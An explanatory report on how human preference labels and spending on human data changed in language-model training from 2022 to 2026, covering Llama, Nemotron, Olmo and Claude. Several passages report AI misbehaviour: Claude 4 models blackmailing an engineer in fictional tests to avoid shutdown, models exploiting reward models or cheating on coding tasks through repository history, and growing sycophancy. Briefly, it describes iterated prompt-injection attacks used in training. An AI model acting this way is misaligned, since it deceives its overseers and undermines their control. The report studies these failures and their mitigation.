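The 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues needed at most a few thousand comparisons for each robotics task or Atari game. Language models took far more. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of 40 contractors. The training data included demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and rankings of responses to about 33,000. Each ranking covered four to nine responses, equivalent to 6 to 36 comparisons. The rankings therefore amount to about 33,000 labels if each ranking counts as one label, or about 198,000 to 1.2 million if each comparison does.

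Meta's annotators produced 1,418,091 comparisons for *Llama 2* in 2023, the largest total in any of the papers discussed here. Meta collected them in weekly batches so that the reward model kept up with changes in the language model. It also used 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets, but more than a million of those were based on votes by StackExchange users. For Llama 3, Meta collected new human comparisons in each of six rounds and had annotators edit some of the responses they preferred, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta published the share of comparisons of each type but not the total.

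NVIDIA relied much more on AI-generated data. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) puts the human contribution at about 20,000 items and the synthetic share at more than 98%. This is consistent with the sizes of the training stages, since 20,000 items would be 1.4% of the combined total of 1 million fine-tuning examples and up to 460,000 preference pairs. However, NVIDIA trained the reward model entirely on human-annotated data (10,000 items), and that model then picked the winner in most of the synthetic pairs.

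*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public NVIDIA dataset for which more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions judged 40,476 pairs of responses. Each pair had three to five judges, so there are at least 121,000 individual judgments. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) later reused these labels, so adding up the three models' human labels would count the same pairs three times.

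The Allen Institute for AI went further with *Olmo 3* (2025). Neither a person nor an AI rater judged the 200,000 pairs in the preference data for its reasoning model. Instead, the developers paired a large Qwen model's response with a small Qwen model's and assumed that the large model's was better, which is the shortcut that Melikidze and colleagues tested.

NVIDIA's papers from 2026 give less detail about human labels. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) explains that larger language models had become more likely to exploit the reward model's weaknesses, so NVIDIA enlarged both the reward model and its training data. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) mentions "newly collected preference data". Neither account of this training states how many human judgments were used.

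| Date | Source | Human labels | AI-generated or automatic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | Demonstrations for 13,000 prompts, rankings for 33,000 | Reward model scores for responses to 31,000 prompts |
| July 2023 | *Llama 2* | 1.42 million comparisons by Meta's annotators | 33,139 synthetic comparisons |
| June 2024 | *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* | About 20,000 items | About 1.4 million examples and pairs |
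| July 2024 | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Six rounds of comparisons, no total | Synthetic examples in each round |
| December 2025 | *Nemotron-Cascade* | About 50,000 reused items | About 32,000 pairs |
| December 2025 | *Nemotron 3 Nano* | Up to about 180,000 reused comparisons | Most of 18 million fine-tuning examples |
| December 2025 | *Olmo 3* | None for the 200,000 preference pairs | 2.27 million fine-tuning examples with AI-written answers |
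| June 2026 | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | No count for the reward model | 545,431 maths solutions that an AI judge approved |
| October 2026 | *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | New preference data, no count | AI scores on several criteria per response |

The table compares developers with different budgets and aims, so the apparent steep fall in human labels after 2023 may partly reflect those differences. NVIDIA's datasets allow a fairer comparison over time. For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 annotators in the United States graded 37,120 responses. The 2024 dataset had about 10,000 items, and the 2025 one had 40,476 pairs. Meanwhile, NVIDIA's fine-tuning data grew from 1 million examples for Nemotron-4 to more than 18 million for Nemotron 3 Nano. The units differ, and NVIDIA may have bought labels it didn't publish. But in its public data, people kept labelling, and the human share fell because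 AI-generated data multiplied.

The human share is even smaller if the total includes the comparisons a reward model makes during training. At each step of RLHF for *Nemotron 3 Nano*, the language model wrote 16 responses to each of 128 prompts, and the reward model made 16 comparisons per prompt. That is 2,048 comparisons a step, so within 20 steps the reward model had made more comparisons than the HelpSteer3 dataset has pairs.

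Published totals also leave out labels that developers paid for and discarded. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' publications, notes that for its 2022 paper on RLHF, Anthropic kept only comparisons in which the crowdworker expressed more than the weakest preference. Wang and colleagues dropped judgments that were far from the others on the same pair and removed the pair if the remaining judges still disagreed strongly.

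The biggest gap in these records is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published no comparable label counts for their current flagship models. Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, despite having the strongest AI models to do it. This is good evidence that demand continued, but it doesn't show whether the number of labels was rising or falling.

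### Spending on human data

Zhu and Kang estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that human data cost about 3.1 times as much as computing in 2024. They added up revenue estimates for labelling companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, then divided the total by the reported computing cost of training leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

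The labelling companies' revenue includes sales to other customers and for other purposes, while the computing costs cover only the final training runs of released models. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that they left out infrastructure and earlier research. If half the revenue came from other work, and experiments cost twice as much as the final runs, human data would cost about half as much as computing (3.1 × 0.5 / 3 ≈ 0.5) instead of three times as much.

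Zhu and Kang's estimate of growth is weaker. They report that labelling costs grew by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew by a factor of 1.3. They cite revenue of about $870 million for Scale AI alone in 2024. If that were the whole market, 88-fold growth would mean that all the suppliers together earned only about $10 million in 2023. They attribute most of the growth to Mercor, but Mercor was too small in 2024 to affect the total that much. The figure may be an average of the companies' separate growth rates, in which one tiny company can outweigh the rest.

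Zhu and Kang also calculate that data for MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, would have cost 28 times as much as its $500,000 of computing, assuming that a person labelled each of 140,000 training examples for $100. Even if that price were ten times too high, they argue, the data would still cost about three times as much as the computing. Both estimates assume that people labelled the examples. If an AI rated them instead, at the $0.06 per rating that Lee and colleagues estimated, the labels would cost $8,400, or less than 2% of the computing.

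Mercor's accounts are better evidence that spending has risen. Financial documents seen by The Information show gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, implying about $361 million for 2025. Makers of foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, supplied 91% of the first-half revenue. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that Mercor's annualized revenue rose from $760 million at the end of 2025 to $3 billion at the end of October 2026. Annualized revenue scales up a recent period to a full year, so it is much higher than actual annual revenue when a company is growing quickly.

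Some of Mercor's growth may have come from customers who switched from other suppliers. But the company also expects new demand. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* describes its plans for an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win Chinese model developers as clients.

The number of labels people produced can't be inferred from revenue alone. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子, which would come to $409 million for the first half of 2026. At $50 an hour, that would pay for about 98 million five-minute judgments or 2 million four-hour tasks. A shift from quick comparisons to longer tasks could therefore greatly reduce the number of labels even as spending rose.

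The number of people registered with a supplier is no better a measure. TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* cites the company's claim that its network includes more than five million experts, but Mercor says it pays about 30,000 contractors. It also says it spends three times as much on running AI models as on salaries, so its customers are paying for AI work as well as human expertise.

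### Capabilities or oversight

None of these figures separates spending on oversight from spending on new capabilities. Suppliers' advertising suggests that much of the money goes to capabilities. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes that "Labs want models that do economically valuable work" and describes the company's business as training and evaluating models on real-world tasks.

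*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) tests five datasets from Surge AI, a competitor of Mercor. The datasets cover software engineering, following instructions with many constraints, using tools, reading charts and answering questions about company documents. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA used professional assignments from another supplier, AfterQuery, to prepare for GDPval, a benchmark of tasks that professionals are paid to do.

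The same training can improve both capability and safety. On one test of office automation, the original Nemotron 3.5 Super often acted without looking up the rule that applied. In 74.3% of tasks, it never opened the inbox or Slack. Training on Surge's tool-use dataset cut that share to 41.2%. The developer was paying for a more capable office assistant, but an agent that checks the rules before acting is also less likely to cause harm.

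A small share of the spending could still pay for a lot of oversight. If 2% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 went on human labels for safety tests, that $12.3 million would buy nearly 2.5 million labels at $5 each. The 2% is an invented figure, and the real share could be much higher or lower.

### From judging answers to building tasks

In the comparison work of 2022, each human judgment applied to one set of responses. Developers now often need someone to define success for a task once, so that software or an AI judge can grade every attempt. The reinforcement learning data for *Nemotron 3 Nano* includes about 350,000 such tasks, each with a correct answer, a set of tests, or instructions for an AI judge. In one set of about 1,000 simulated banking conversations, the model has to solve problems such as unblocking a customer's credit card, and a program checks whether the bank's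 database ends up in the right state.

NVIDIA took many of these tasks from existing collections and had AI models generate others, rather than having people write most of them from scratch. Someone still has to make sure that a high score means good work. While preparing programming tasks for *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA's developers realized that the model could cheat by finding the correct solution in a project's later history. They deleted that history and blocked the commands that could download it again. This work protected the grading of every later attempt, but a count of human labels would not include it.

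Suppliers are adapting too. Mercor bought Deeptune in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). Deeptune designs simulated software environments where models can practise tasks. According to 茄子, some researchers expect such environments to replace human feedback for certain kinds of work.

Written principles and rubrics reduce the need for repeated judgments in a similar way. The reward model for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* can evaluate responses against principles that developers supply, so developers can change what gets rewarded in training without retraining the reward model. However, a badly worded principle affects every response that the model evaluates against it.

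Some safety training also requires no human label for each attempt. To teach *Nemotron 3 Ultra* to ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents, NVIDIA had one AI model rewrite an attack until it worked on another model. A program then checked whether the model in training carried out the attacker's instruction. This works because the failure is easy to define. A program couldn't as easily check whether advice to a worried patient was too reassuring.

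### Teaching Claude with documents and advice

When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, most of the data for making them helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary RLHF data from chats. In fictional tests where the models acted as agents, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that the chat data had not prepared the models for such situations.

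Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 AI-written examples that resembled the tests, keeping only those in which an AI judge rated the assistant's behaviour as good. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Choosing the examples with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even worse, probably because that model had learned from labels on ordinary chats and could not reliably assess an agent with an incentive to commit blackmail.

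The best results came from examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Kutasov and colleagues generated these in six steps:

1. They divided Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, into sections.
2. They generated situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Claude drafted the user's request.
4. Claude reviewed and improved the request.
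5. Claude wrote a response, with instructions to follow the constitution.
6. Claude reread the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit it better.

Training on 3 million tokens of these examples reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 1%, which had taken 85 million tokens with examples resembling the tests. The rewriting in the last step mattered most, because without it the rate was 19%. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of alignment.

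In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on AI-written documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement from this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

People wrote the constitution, designed the tests and decided which version of the data worked best, but no step in the advice pipeline requires a person to label individual responses. This is strong evidence that developers can get results from a written explanation of good behaviour that they might otherwise have sought from thousands of labels. But Kutasov and colleagues did not compare their method with buying new human labels for the same situations, so their results don't show that such labels would have failed. They also warn that their methods can't replace good reinforcement learning and that their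 tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

Other substitutes for human labels can make behaviour worse. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines an Olmo 3 model with 7 billion parameters. Its preference training included 125,000 pairs labelled by model size, 125,000 judged by a GPT model and 10,000 longer conversations. After this training, its rate of sycophantic agreement, or going along with users to please them, more than doubled. The pairs labelled by model size produced more of it than the pairs GPT judged. Human labels might not have prevented this, since people can also prefer answers that flatter them.

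### Cuts to rater teams

In September 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, had laid off at least 500 data annotators, about a third of its annotation team. xAI cut generalists and said it would expand its team of specialists tenfold. The same month, Wired reported that more than 200 contractors who evaluated Google's AI products had lost their jobs. Many worked through GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company, where raters were also helping to train a system to rate responses automatically.

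These reports show that some raters lost work while total spending on human data was rising. The xAI cuts fit the shift from quick general judgments to expert tasks, and the GlobalLogic report suggests that automation threatened some raters' jobs. Neither shows that the number of human labels fell across the industry, because developers can move work between teams or suppliers.

Work can also stop for reasons unrelated to AI raters. Meta paused its projects with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed them by July, according to 茄子.

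### Decisions that people's judgments changed

Training papers occasionally mention a decision that changed because someone read a model's responses. While developing *Llama 2*, Meta's researchers noticed that the third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines. They had trained it only on responses from the version just before it, so for later versions they brought back the best responses from all earlier rounds. The 1.4 million comparisons don't include this informal reading.

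*Olmo 3* also describes "vibe-testing", in which the developers asked candidate versions of the model a series of questions and used their impressions of the answers to help choose the final one. People may therefore have helped select a model even if its paper reports no human labels for its preference pairs.

Formal human evaluations can be small. For Nemotron-4, trained annotators graded responses to 136 prompts. That may be enough to compare general quality, but even with no failures on 136 prompts, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 2.2% on the failure rate. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* does not say what NVIDIA would have done if the grades had been worse.

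Anthropic's account is clearer about what its findings led to. Tests of Claude 4 during training revealed the blackmail problem, among others, and Anthropic rebuilt its safety training in response. But Kutasov and colleagues don't separate what people found by reading transcripts from what automated tests detected, so the change can't be credited to human labels alone.

Even less is public about how people supervise models after release. The training papers don't report how many of a model's actions people review, how long each review takes or how often a reviewer stops an action. Chan and colleagues have proposed that companies record measures like these, but their proposal has no data on what companies do now.

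The published examples are also a biased sample. Developers are more likely to describe a review that found an interesting problem than one that changed nothing, and they may not notice problems that a review they didn't do would have caught. Measuring the effect of human labels would require developers to publish the complete decision logs described earlier, including cases where the labels made no difference.
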